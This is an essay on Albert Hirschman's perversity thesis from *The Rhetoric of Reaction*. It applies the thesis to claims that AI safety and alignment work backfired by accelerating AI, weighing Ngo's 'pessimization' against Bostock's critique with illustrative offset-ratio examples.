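# Hirschman's perversity thesis and the claim that AI safety work backfired

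## Hirschman's three theses and the charge against AI safety

The perversity thesis is the claim that an action meant to improve something makes it worse. The economist Albert O. Hirschman named the argument in the late 1980s, after noticing how often opponents of reform had used it since the French Revolution, and examined it at length in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). His examples were revolutions, elections and welfare. In recent years several writers have made a similar charge against people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI), saying that they made the technology arrive sooner by warning about it, researching it and founding companies to build it carefully.

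### Hirschman and his book

Hirschman (1915–2012) grew up in Berlin and left Germany in 1933. He studied in Paris, London and Trieste, interrupting his studies to fight in the Spanish Civil War. He later enlisted in the French army, and when it collapsed in 1940 he fled south and became assistant to Varian Fry, an American who had come to Marseille to get endangered refugees out of France. Hirschman traded currency on the black market, obtained forged passports and explored the escape routes over the Pyrenees himself. Fry's group helped some 2,000 people escape, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's obituary, *Albert O. Hirschman 1915–2012* (2012). Hirschman went on to work on the Marshall Plan in Washington, spent four years in Colombia, mostly as an economic adviser, and held posts at Yale, Columbia and Harvard before spending his last working decades at the Institute.

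A Colombian land law of 1936 gave Hirschman an early reason to distrust claims that a reform had backfired. The law was meant to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts held that it had done the reverse, because landowners responded by ejecting their tenants, who became landless labourers. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) recalled that conservatives and radicals alike repeated this story so automatically that he grew suspicious and checked the historical record. He became certain that the law's critics had been unfair to it and that it had done a fair amount of good.

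The book's more immediate cause was a group that the Ford Foundation gathered in 1985, soon after Ronald Reagan's re-election, to discuss what people were then calling the crisis of the welfare state. Hirschman was a member, and the opening remarks by the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf prompted him to start. He presented a shortened first chapter as a Tanner Lecture at the University of Michigan in April 1988. He was openly partisan. His friend Luca Meldolesi (2020), in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, quotes his later admission that anger at the neoconservative offensive probably explained the tone of the first five chapters. In The American Prospect, Hirschman more mildly called the book in part a polemic. While writing it he noticed that progressives had stock arguments too, and he added a sixth chapter about them. He then asked for a new title with the word "intransigence" in it, but his publisher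 refused, saying the average American would not know the word.

### Marshall's three stages and the three reactions

Dahrendorf had reminded the group of two lectures that the English sociologist T. H. Marshall gave at Cambridge in February 1949. In *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, Marshall (1950) divided citizenship into three parts. Civil rights are the rights a person needs to be free: liberty of the person, freedom of speech and faith, the right to own property and make contracts, and access to justice. Political rights give people a share in power, as voters or as members of an elected body. Social rights range from a modest level of economic security to living a civilised life by the standards of one's society, which in practice means schools and social services.

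Marshall assigned each part a formative century in English history: the eighteenth for civil rights, the nineteenth for political rights and the twentieth for social rights. He asked his audience to treat the dates loosely. The civil period had to stretch from the late seventeenth century to the Reform Act of 1832, and even after that Act fewer than one man in five could vote. Still, he described a steady advance, and in the Britain of 1949, with its new welfare state, the last stage looked nearly complete.

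By the 1980s it no longer did. Dahrendorf thought Marshall had been too optimistic about the third stage. Hirschman thought the trouble had started much earlier, because each of the three advances had provoked a powerful ideological counterattack.

The first was the reaction to the French Revolution and its Declaration of the Rights of Man. Early opponents refused to separate good from bad in the Revolution, so they rejected the Declaration along with everything else. The British statesman Edmund Burke opened his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) with a long attack on the Declaration.

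The second reaction, against the spread of the vote, ran from about the 1870s past the First World War and was much more diffuse. Its writers disparaged the new voters, though few proposed taking their votes away. Flaubert called universal suffrage the shame of the human spirit, Nietzsche wrote of the herd instinct, and the French author Gustave Le Bon argued in an 1895 bestseller that crowds cannot reason. Hirschman suspected that this reaction, though the least organised, did the most damage, since it may have helped to destroy democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars.

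The third reaction was the campaign against the welfare state, which was still under way in 1988. Hirschman thought then that it was too early to judge how it would turn out.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman found that opponents kept using the same three arguments across these episodes. He joked that he must have an inborn urge toward symmetry, because he had matched Marshall's trio with two trios of his own.

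The perversity thesis holds that a reform will move society in the opposite direction from the one the reformers wanted. This is a stronger claim than the ordinary complaint that a policy will disappoint or have side effects. In the classic example, Burke predicted in 1790, three years before the Terror, that the French pursuit of liberty would end in the rule of an "ignoble oligarchy", and he pictured soldiers putting down disorder: "Massacre, torture, hanging! These are your rights of men!" Hirschman traced the idea to the economics of Burke's day. Adam Smith had shown how selfish conduct could produce unintended public benefits. Burke turned this around, so that people striving for the public good produced a calamity.

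Burke may not belong under this heading. In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the political theorist John Dunn (1991) argued that Burke mainly feared that rebuilding the whole French state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights, which is a warning about losing something old. Dunn seems to be right about Burke, and the difficulty is a general one, because the label depends on what one takes the reformers to have been trying to do. The revolutionaries' action was perverse if they sought liberty and tyranny followed, but not if they sought democracy and liberty was lost as a result.

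The futility thesis is that an attempted reform will change nothing that matters. Its motto is the French journalist Alphonse Karr's *plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose* (the more things change, the more they stay the same). Italian social scientists of the late nineteenth century made this argument about democracy, insisting that no redesign of political institutions ever changes who is subordinate to whom. The futility thesis is hard to reconcile with the perversity thesis, since a measure can hardly have both no effect and a disastrous one. Hirschman observed that the two arguments generally come from different critics.

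The jeopardy thesis is that a reform will endanger something valuable already achieved. A critic who uses it can grant that the reform is feasible and even attractive in itself. Nineteenth-century opponents of a wider franchise argued this way when they warned that mass voting would threaten private property and the individual liberty that earlier generations had only recently secured. Their successors could argue that the welfare state endangered both liberty and democracy.

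### Why critics accept the goal and attack the means

Hirschman argued that since the Enlightenment, most people have believed in progress and approved of aims such as freedom, self-government and the relief of poverty. A critic who attacks such an aim directly loses the audience, so it works better to endorse the aim, sincerely or not, and argue that a particular measure will have the opposite effect. English opponents of poor relief argued this way when they said it created paupers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in The New York Review of Books after Hirschman's death, found the same argument in the American debate over guns, where opponents of restrictions say that the restrictions will increase violence.

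Perversity has another advantage over jeopardy and futility. If a measure worsens the problem it was meant to solve, there is nothing to weigh, and its own supporters have the most reason to drop it. An argument from jeopardy has to persuade listeners to weigh unlike things, such as a little more equality against a little less freedom. An argument from futility gives them only a weak reason to hold back, because a measure that does nothing also does no harm.

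The drawback, as Dunn pointed out, is that the argument is very hard to believe. People who do not already want to accept it will usually do so only when experience has given them strong reason to be afraid.

Hirschman made two qualifications that readers of his book often miss. He thought that any group out of power, not just conservatives, will use the argument when criticising those who govern. He also wrote that perverse effects do occur, though much less often than people allege.

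### The charge against AI safety

AI safety is research, advocacy and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, which many who work on it believe could include human extinction. Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems do what people intend. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists jointly fund, as aiming to ensure that AI systems "operate according to our goals". AlgorithmWatch says that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has contributed $336 million to such research.

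Capabilities are what AI systems can do, such as writing software or proving theorems, as distinct from whether they do it safely. Acceleration means that more capable AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition but usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

Almost nobody argues in favour of catastrophe, so AI safety has the kind of goal that the critics Hirschman described preferred not to attack. People attack its record instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stated the charge in its simplest form on 3 February 2023, in a post that the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He wrote that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a writer who has warned for two decades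 that superintelligent machines could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested people in AGI and played a part in the beginnings of two leading AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. He presented this as credit, but Yudkowsky could only take it as an accusation.

Others do mean the claim as a charge against AI safety. An article in Salon (2024) blamed the loudest "AI doomers" for doing more than their share to launch and sustain the race to build the technology. Ben Landau-Taylor, who opposes AI regulation, argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that over two decades these advocates "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He argued that they are about to do it again, because a government that comes to believe AI is supremely powerful will develop it for military purposes. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect AGI soon,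 but he accepts the advocates' premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that their strategy fails anyway. This is very close to the manoeuvre Hirschman described.

That description does not fit Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) holds that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that three leading companies pushed towards AGI in the name of safety. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals pessimization. Yet he does not want to defeat the field's purpose. He regards alignment researchers as more earnest about their effect on the world than any comparable group, and wants them to answer for what they did. He also does not make the full charge, because he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. In *Maybe it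 was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj raises a similar doubt about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Being right about AI may have drawn its members into helping to build it.

These writers disagree about regulation, how near AGI is, and whether its early arrival would be bad, but they make the same causal claim. The claim is memorable because it is ironic, but it needs other support. Altman helped start OpenAI, so his account of the founders' motives is some evidence. However, he gives no reason in his post to think that people with other motives would not have founded a similar company a year or two later.

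Hirschman's own examples show that the form of the argument reveals little about whether it is correct. In 1790 Burke predicted tyranny in France, and it came within a few years. In the 1950s Colombians across the political spectrum agreed that their land law had ruined the tenants, but by Hirschman's account they were wrong. The reasoning was much the same in both cases. With AI safety, too, it is hard to tell when the charge rests on evidence and when people are repeating it without any.

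## What counts as a perverse effect

Hirschman counted an outcome as a perverse effect only if a reform worsened the very dimension it was meant to improve, so disappointing results and side effects do not count. The perversity thesis is the claim that such an outcome has happened or will happen. In his 1988 lecture, Hirschman said that critics of reform try to show that reformers are world worseners in this sense. He coined the word *Weltverschlechterer* for people who make the world worse, as the opposite of *Weltverbesserer*, a mocking German word for people who want to improve it.

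A government might cap the price of bread to make it cheaper. If bakers then bake less and queues form, the policy has a bad side effect. In Hirschman's perverse case, sellers divert flour to other uses and sell some of the bread on the black market, and the average price ends up higher than it was before the cap. Hirschman noted that economists can easily show that this might happen, but that it is not certain.

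### Four conditions

Hirschman's definition, with one change, gives four conditions for a perverse effect. First, people acted to achieve a stated aim. Second, the harm was to that same aim, rather than to some other good. Third, their action caused the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. Fourth, the harm was larger than whatever the action contributed to the aim.

Whether AI safety work backfired depends on which aim we judge it against, as with Burke and the French revolutionaries. "Making AI go well" is too vague an aim, because one person may mean that AI should arrive later and another that companies should build it more carefully. The same research may serve one of these aims while damaging the other.

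An effect is perverse only if it harms the aim that the work was meant to serve, which excludes some complaints about AI safety that may well be justified. In *What just happened?*, for example, Ngo objects that work on making chatbots harmless turned into a way of enforcing political views. If he is right, that is a real harm. But most of the alignment researchers he knew at OpenAI saw this work as a step towards preventing catastrophes, which are a different kind of harm.

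The definition of a perverse effect should compare the outcome with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action in question. Hirschman spoke of reformers leaving the world in worse shape than before the reform, but things also get worse for other reasons. He quoted the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who wrote in 1971 that efforts to deal with distress themselves increase distress. Glazer argued that families, churches and local communities were breaking down, and that the state weakened them further by taking over their functions. Since the breakdown was already under way by his own account, distress might have risen without any welfare programmes, and a before-and-after comparison would blame the programmes for all of the increase. Similarly, AI has become far more capable since people began to organise around its dangers, but that sequence alone does not show that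 they sped up its progress.

The counterfactual test has to apply to both benefits and harms. A commenter on Ngo's essay complained of a kind of "accounting fraud" in which people take credit for the good they did, as if nobody else would have done it, but excuse the harm as something that would have happened anyway. Likewise, a critic who blames the AI safety field for every advance its members made has to credit it with every safety improvement they made, or else ask in both cases what others would have done.

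The answer also depends on whether one imagines the absence of a single researcher or of the whole field. Ngo points out that researchers at AI companies often defended their work by saying that someone else would do it if they did not, when the most likely replacement was another researcher who also professed to care about alignment. It might be true that any one of them leaving would have changed little, but it would not follow that the field as a whole had little effect.

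### Weighing harm against benefit

Many actions have some effects that work against their purpose, but Hirschman thought that some of the gain usually survives. Seat belts may make a few drivers careless without raising the number of deaths. A government that devalues its currency to improve its balance of payments will usually lose part of the improvement to inflation, but seldom all of it. The reason he gave is that policymakers who take small, repeated steps learn from earlier results and have a good chance of catching a policy that is backfiring.

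An indirect effect that cancels part or all of an action's direct benefit is an offset. Its size relative to the benefit can be written as a ratio:

offset ratio = indirect harm ÷ direct benefit

Both quantities must refer to the same aim and use the same unit. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the action helped, but less than it first appeared to. A ratio of 1 means it had no net effect. Only a ratio above 1 indicates a perverse effect.

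Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent without any safety work, and that safety work directly lowers it by 5 percentage points. The same work also makes AI more useful, which brings investment and speeds up progress, and the faster progress adds back some of the risk.

| Toy example | Small offset | Large offset |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safety work | 20% | 20% |
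| Direct benefit of the work | −5 points | −5 points |
| Harm from acceleration | +2 points | +7 points |
| Resulting risk | 17% | 22% |
| Offset ratio | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 |

In both columns, the safety work caused acceleration and the acceleration was harmful. A critic who proved both claims would be right in either case, but only the right-hand column describes a perverse effect.

The ratio depends as much on the benefit as on the harm. If the work had lowered the risk by 1 point instead of 5, even the small offset of 2 points would give a ratio of 2. Sam Marks raised this point in a comment on Ngo's essay. Marks leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. He agreed that much alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so had attracted investment, and that he should change course if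 researchers who had made choices like his had made things worse. But he thought Ngo was assuming that the benefit was close to zero, and he asked for a more careful analysis of it. Ngo replied that this would mean evaluating counterfactuals that he does not think anyone can reliably evaluate.

He has a point. If we know only that the benefit and the harm each lie between 1 and 8 points, their ratio could be anything from 0.125 to 8. But that uncertainty is as much a problem for critics as for defenders, since nobody can say the field backfired without some idea of both.

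Some people in the field have openly accepted that an offset exists. Ngo quotes Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He had hoped that the safety benefit would be larger than the speedup, which in effect means a ratio below 1. He thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

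### When acceleration is the opposite of the aim

Whether acceleration is the reverse of safety depends on what the people involved were trying to do, but writers who claim that AI safety work backfired often assume that it is.

If people working on AI safety wanted to delay advanced AI but instead brought it sooner, their work had a perverse effect. If they wanted to lower the risk of catastrophe, a critic would also have to show that the lost time reduced safety more than the work improved it, because the work could have sped up AI and still left the world safer than it would otherwise have been.

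Even people who campaign to delay AI usually want the delay for the sake of something else. According to Magnus Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause*, the main motive for a pause is that safety work is far behind where it needs to be for humanity to stay in control, and needs time to catch up with capabilities. On that view, someone who failed to delay AI but got safety work to catch up another way would have achieved what the campaigners ultimately want.

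A commenter on Ngo's essay made the same distinction. If someone believes that speeding up AI is extremely bad, proof that they sped it up is enough to show that they failed by their own standards. But the commenter thought that most of the researchers Ngo criticises believe only that acceleration is bad if all else is equal, and that other effects of their work can and often do outweigh it. To refute them, a critic has to show that they weighed these effects wrongly, not just that they accelerated AI.

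Extending the toy example shows what the extra premise involves. Suppose safety work brings dangerous AI forward by two years. If people would have used each of those years to lower the risk by 1 point, losing both leaves the risk 2 points higher, and the offset ratio is 0.4. If they would have lowered it by 3.5 points a year, the loss is 7 points and the ratio is 1.4. The acceleration is the same in both cases, so whether the effect is perverse depends on what people would have done with the time.

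One commenter argued that companies will eventually fix any flaw that visibly hurts their products, so safety researchers gain very little by helping them do it early. The commenter added that the faster pace leaves fewer years to think about problems that are hard to explain and that no company has a commercial reason to solve, and assumed by default that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless". Another participant replied that this conflates two thresholds, because a problem may be obvious enough for a company to work on it long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. On this view, early work could still make a difference.

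A more sceptical commenter asked what anyone would have done with extra years. The commenter argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field fifteen years ago, researchers at Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly. Those who were worried would have had fewer allies inside the companies and might have been too afraid of advancing capabilities to do much useful research. If so, the extra years would have been worth little.

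Some people go further and argue that acceleration in the early years makes AI safer by using up overhang. Overhang is unused potential for progress, such as spare computing power, that developers could later exploit all at once. With less of it, they say, progress is slower when AI is close to dangerous and each month of research matters most. In terms of the ratio, the harm from acceleration would then be negative. Ngo thinks people have used this argument as an excuse. All of these positions rest on judgement, and nobody who argued over them measured what a year was worth.

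Many alignment researchers said they wanted to advance alignment faster than capabilities, an aim that falls between delay and lower risk. To show a perverse effect on that aim, one would have to show that alignment is in a worse state, for AI systems as capable as today's, than it would have been if those researchers had done nothing. Rapid growth in capabilities would not be enough to show this.

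### Pessimization and ordinary failure

Ngo, whom the podcast Manifold introduces as an independent researcher and former member of OpenAI's governance team, uses "pessimization" for a broader idea than the perverse effect and divides it into three forms. In direct pessimization, an enemy chooses actions because they will hurt you. In indirect pessimization, your efforts help people who mean you no harm bring about the opposite of what you want. In perverse pessimization, a group nominally devoted to a goal works against it, for instance because its members would lose their standing if the problem went away.

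Hirschman's perverse effect is closest to the indirect form, which is where Ngo placed the early years of AI safety. Advocates convinced people that AGI would matter enormously but gave them little to do about the risk, so much of the new interest went into founding companies to build AGI. The main difference is that a perverse effect is a single outcome, while Ngo describes a tendency that recurs in people, organisations and whole movements, presumably for discoverable reasons.

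J Bostock (2025), in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, denied that any such tendency exists. Bostock offered less mysterious explanations of what went wrong in the examples of communism, environmentalism and AI safety.

Activists sometimes lose without causing the outcome they opposed. Early advocates said that AI was dangerous and that companies would be reckless, and some people ignored them and built the companies. If the companies would have appeared anyway, the condition of causation fails. The advocates and the builders are then only associated, though outside observers who see them in the same circles suppose that one group produced the other.

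In some fields, one large mistake by activists can outweigh everything else they achieve. Bostock thinks AI safety advocates underestimated how many people would understand that AI was going to be huge but not that it was a threat. Unlike the explanation that the movement simply lost, this one does not clear it of blame. If the mistake did more harm than the movement's other work did good, the result was a perverse effect, even if the cause was ordinary.

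Opportunists are harder to classify. Bostock argues that some businessmen used the words "AI safety" to raise money without caring about safety, much as people with no interest in nature raise environmental objections when someone wants to build next door. Such a businessman got the money or company he wanted, so the result was not the opposite of his aim. But the AI safety movement may have supplied the slogan, donors and trust he exploited, and whether its work backfired depends on whether he could have raised the money without them.

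Bostock's main objection is that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that never makes mistakes. Real movements face choices in which every option has drawbacks. A group protesting against an oil refinery on a wetland, for example, could recruit people who care about carbon emissions, wildlife or the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who oppose big companies on principle, but it doesn't know how many of them it needs. Those who love the countryside may oppose a solar farm next year, but they may also be the only allies with enough people to stop farmers from ploughing up a moor. A group that refused all such compromises would have to shut down, and whoever replaced it might do worse.

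Bostock therefore compares each movement with its likely replacement. By this measure, the Bolsheviks were probably worse than the average revolution that might have happened instead. Bostock is unsure about organised environmentalism, but says AI safety performed "well above replacement", because the people interested in advanced AI would otherwise have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the danger until it was too late.

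Bostock is right not to judge a movement against a flawless one, since everyone falls short of that standard and falling short is not a perverse effect. Comparing the movement with a replacement works only if someone would have filled the gap, because the replacement is then part of the counterfactual. If nobody would have, the movement should be compared with its absence, and it could do more harm than good even if it did better than a hypothetical rival. Bostock's favourable verdict on AI safety also assumes much of what is in dispute. Optimistic futurists existed in any case, but critics complain that AI safety gave them ideas, colleagues and money, and Bostock offers no evidence about how far they would have got without these.

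Commenters on Ngo's 2026 essay had a similar argument. One suggested that Anthropic's founders had worsened alignment relative to capabilities, since most of their staff work on capabilities and many might otherwise have done safety research elsewhere. Another objected to the word "pessimised" here, saying it should mean making something worse than if one had done nothing, whereas the first commenter's baseline was a world in which everybody worked only on safety. By that logic, the objector said, effective altruists have pessimised animal welfare, because some of them work on other causes. The objector thought that AI safety as a whole had advanced alignment relative to capabilities, but found the narrower charge against Anthropic's founders plausible enough to take seriously.

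Ngo replied to Bostock and conceded much of his criticism. He agreed that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult. He had made much the same criticism of "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for situations in which individually sensible choices add up to a result that nobody wants. Ngo thought Alexander was comparing the real world with one of perfect coordination. He concluded that people should not use such concepts as direct guides to action, because a movement whose guiding rule was to avoid pessimizing would fill with accusations until it collapsed. He hoped instead that the concept would lead people towards virtue ethics, which focuses on good character rather than rules or calculated results.

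Bostock then restated the idea in a form both could nearly accept. In this version, activists' small errors do more damage than they would elsewhere because activists have opponents, and anyone who groups these failures under one name is predicting that one remedy will help with most of them. Ngo called this closer, but he did not think activists were unusual. He expects that law firms also often work against their professed respect for the law, and that this surprises people less.

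He also conceded that if he fails to specify the mechanisms of pessimization more formally and precisely, which is one of his main research goals, that should count as "a significant strike against the concept". Without a mechanism, the word only redescribes a bad result, and Bostock feared that people would use it instead of finding out why they failed. Another commenter doubted that there was much of a mechanism to find, because the habits of thought that push people away from the truth rarely outweigh the pressure towards it. This commenter thought that most movements that backfired probably had bad luck and made one or two big mistakes.

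The 2026 essay proposes an informal mechanism for one case. Ngo argues that claims about the marginal effect of a piece of research leave plenty of room for rationalisation, and that alignment researchers didn't call it out because they were too reluctant to criticise powerful people. This could explain why they misjudged their own influence, but it does not show that their influence was harmful on balance. Ngo is unsure whether acceleration has been bad for the world, because he says he cannot reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge this. He does claim to know that people who tend to pessimize cannot be trusted with great power. When pressed in the comments, he said his main contention was about the amount of rationalisation, not the amount of harm.

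He also proposed a norm that when people defend their work by appealing to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, others should assume they are rationalising unless they have shown unusual integrity. A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is difficult but that there is no good alternative. The norm would also count against critics, since anyone who says that AI safety left the world in more danger is appealing to the same kind of counterfactual.

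## Whether fitting the pattern counts against an argument

In his 1988 lecture, Hirschman declined to say whether any particular critic of welfare was wrong, but he argued that perverse effects are much rarer than opponents of reform allege. He gave four reasons. First, critics make the same argument whatever the reform. Second, the argument lets them feel cleverer than everyone else. Third, they predict a single outcome when many are possible. Fourth, governments that act in small, repeated steps tend to notice when a policy is backfiring and correct it.

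In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) quotes Hirschman's stated aim in the book, "to establish some presumption" that reasoning of this kind is frequently faulty. Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on critics of AI safety, but evidence can overturn it. Even someone who finds the reasons above convincing should therefore examine the charge before dismissing it.

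### The same argument, whatever the reform

Edward Bulwer-Lytton complained in 1833 that England's Poor Laws, which gave relief to the destitute, had become the "arch-creator of distress". In 1971 Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer simulations of society, explained that social programmes sometimes achieve the reverse of what people want because of feedback loops that the human mind cannot follow. Charles Murray wrote of American welfare programmes in 1984: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." In *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, the legal scholar Justin Driver found such arguments among respectable critics of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, who seldom attacked the Act directly and relied instead on claims of perversity, futility and jeopardy.

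If people say the same thing about poor relief, welfare and civil rights, they probably did not get it from studying each case, but that is little evidence about the reforms themselves. A reviewer in the conservative magazine Chronicles objected that Hirschman took what he saw as the failure of earlier charges as a sign that the current ones were also false or wildly exaggerated. The reviewer thought that the stock arguments of both left and right had some foundation in reality. An argument may also recur because it is true. If relief does discourage work, observers will notice it in 1833 and again in 1984.

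Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 reforms backfire, and that critics allege a backfire in 45 of those 50 cases and in 570 of the other 950. Of their 615 charges, 45 are correct, or about 7 per cent. A listener who knows only that someone has made the charge should therefore put the chance of a backfire at about 7 per cent, slightly above the 5 per cent for all reforms.

So critics who make the charge indiscriminately give their listeners almost no information, but they do not make a backfire any less likely. The figure of 7 per cent is low because the example assumes that backfires are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 reforms backfired and the critics had the same habits, 450 of their 750 charges would be right, or 60 per cent. Whether we should presume a charge is false therefore depends on how often reforms of that kind backfire, and we cannot learn this by counting accusations.

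### The pleasure of seeing through other people

Anyone who alleges a perverse effect implies that the people who acted had almost no idea what they were doing, and that the critic saw what was going on. Hirschman thought that critics revelled in this. Joseph de Maistre, a royalist opponent of the French Revolution, frankly admitted as much when he wrote that it was sweet to fathom God's design in the midst of general cataclysm. Hirschman asked whether people were embracing the perverse effect in order to feel good about themselves. Sunstein connects this to what psychologists call desirability bias, the tendency to believe something much more readily if we would like it to be true.

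This is a good reason for critics to check their reasoning, but it applies to Hirschman's admirers too. He wrote with some satisfaction that his method made certain "deep thinkers" look less impressive, and sometimes comical. A reader who learns to recognise the three theses can take the same satisfaction in seeing through conservatives, without looking at any evidence about the reform. Dunn warned that once people become suspicious of overused arguments, the suspicion will spread to their own beliefs. He thought the most effective way to defeat an argument was to show that it is fallacious or does not apply to the case, which naming its type does not do.

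In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, the political theorist Richard Shorten (2015) objects that Hirschman portrays opponents of reform as too calculating. In Hirschman's account, they typically begin by saying that a reform will achieve nothing. If it plainly has effects, they switch to saying that it makes matters worse or endangers something else. Shorten replies that people also use rhetoric to persuade themselves, so they may shape an argument to suit an audience and still believe it.

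If he is right, looking for insincerity is a poor way to test an argument. Checking whether a critic has switched arguments is more useful, because anyone can do it. Someone who predicted that a reform would do nothing, and now says it has done great harm, has kept the conclusion but replaced the reasons, which should make us trust them less. The switch is a fact about that critic's record, and we could not have learned it from the form of either argument.

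Shorten also doubts that the label "reactionary" fits. He thinks the three theses describe conservatism, which treats change as a gamble, whereas reactionaries are concerned with where their society stands in history and appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. He pays less attention, for example, to the prediction of tyranny in Burke's book on the French Revolution than to the passage where Burke writes that ten thousand swords should have leapt from their scabbards to defend Marie-Antoinette. On this view, a person can use the perversity thesis without being a reactionary.

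### One outcome among many

Eighteenth-century Scottish thinkers used the idea of unintended consequences to show that social life is uncertain. People who always expect the exact opposite of what reformers intend treat it as predictable again, which Hirschman called a betrayal of the original idea. His objection applies whatever their motives.

Hirschman listed other possible outcomes besides side effects that cancel only part of a gain. Some side effects are welcome, but few people study them because they create no urgent problem. Some measures have hardly any side effects. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves in one eye to collect a disability benefit, although critics of welfare say that payments encourage people to qualify for them.

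All this is a much stronger objection to someone who assumes that reforms backfire as a rule than to someone who describes a particular mechanism, because a list of possible outcomes does not show how likely each one is. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, whom Sunstein discusses, made the second kind of argument about American retirement plans. Many employers enrol workers automatically, which raises participation. But the default contribution may be only 3 per cent of pay, and workers who would have chosen to save more may leave it there.

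Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 equally paid workers would have joined on their own and saved 6 per cent of their pay. If automatic enrolment raises the number to 90 but all of them stay at 3 per cent, total saving falls by a quarter. The claim that enrolment reduced saving would be a textbook perversity argument, but an employer could settle whether it was true by looking at the payroll.

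Automatic enrolment is an example of a nudge, a measure that steers people towards a choice but leaves them free to make another. Sunstein is one of the best-known advocates of nudges, but he reports that while some have large effects, others have none, and a few worsen the problem they were meant to solve. He concludes that evidence sometimes supports the perversity, futility and jeopardy theses, that true perversity is rare, and that people often put the theses forward with no evidence at all. This is roughly what Hirschman expected. However, researchers can test nudges by trying them on some people and not on others, so Sunstein's finding gives little idea how often larger and less testable undertakings backfire.

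### Boudon's objection and Hirschman's concession

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon wrote a book about perverse effects in 1977, which Hirschman cited in his lecture as a broad survey. Boudon used the term more broadly than Hirschman did. According to Favre (1980), in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante*, he meant an unintended and unforeseen result of many individual actions added together, and he wanted to make this concept one of sociology's main tools. For example, thousands of drivers who leave home early to avoid traffic may cause a jam an hour earlier than usual. Effects of this kind are common. A follower of Boudon and a follower of Hirschman could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether perverse effects are rare.

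In the spring of 1992, Boudon asked in the title of an article in the journal Le Débat whether rhetoric is reactionary. The article appeared with a reply in which Hirschman called the intransigent argument an *idée reçue*, or cliché. This matches his complaint in the lecture that people in these debates follow reflexes. But a cliché can be true, as Hirschman later acknowledged. He reused part of his reply in an essay, Hirschman (1993), *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later*. In a passage from the essay's 1995 reprint, which David Gordon quotes in The Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), Hirschman concedes that finding one of the typical arguments in an attack on a reform "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation".

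Gordon, a libertarian, was amazed that a scholar as eminent as Hirschman had needed critics to point this out. He also objected, more damagingly, that anyone who accepts a proposal's aim but opposes the proposal has to say that it will fail to achieve that aim or will do too much harm elsewhere, so nearly every such objection will fit one of the three theses. This is somewhat overstated, since a critic can also say that a different measure would achieve the same thing more cheaply. But if sound and unsound objections both usually fit the scheme, fitting it cannot help us tell whether an objection is sound.

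After these exchanges, Hirschman's practical advice may be the most useful part of his work. In November 1992, a French government conference on social justice discussed what reformers could learn from the book. Meldolesi recounts that Hirschman advised them to prepare for the standard attacks but also to look for the real dangers in their own proposals, because opponents would be especially quick to notice them. A reformer who took this advice would consider whether a perversity argument had identified a real danger, even when it came from an opponent.

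### Accusers who share the goal

Hirschman mostly studied people who wanted less reform, whereas many who say that AI safety has backfired want more safety, or a better kind. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists, were in a similar position when they criticised nudges. They had argued that research on individual behaviour draws attention away from taxes, regulation and other systemic changes, and so helps the companies that oppose such changes. Sunstein replied that one passage could have come from Hirschman's catalogue. He called their reasoning an argument from distraction, in which a modest reform supposedly prevents a more ambitious one.

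Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, thought he had this backwards. The reforms Hirschman discussed were civil rights, the vote and the welfare state, and Chater and Loewenstein wanted more changes on that scale. They accused industry of using a further rhetorical strategy, blaming individuals, as when oil companies encourage people to worry about their personal carbon footprints. They included themselves among the well-meaning academics who had inadvertently helped industry do this. In a footnote they wrote that pointing out that a solution backfires "is not reactionary when it is true".

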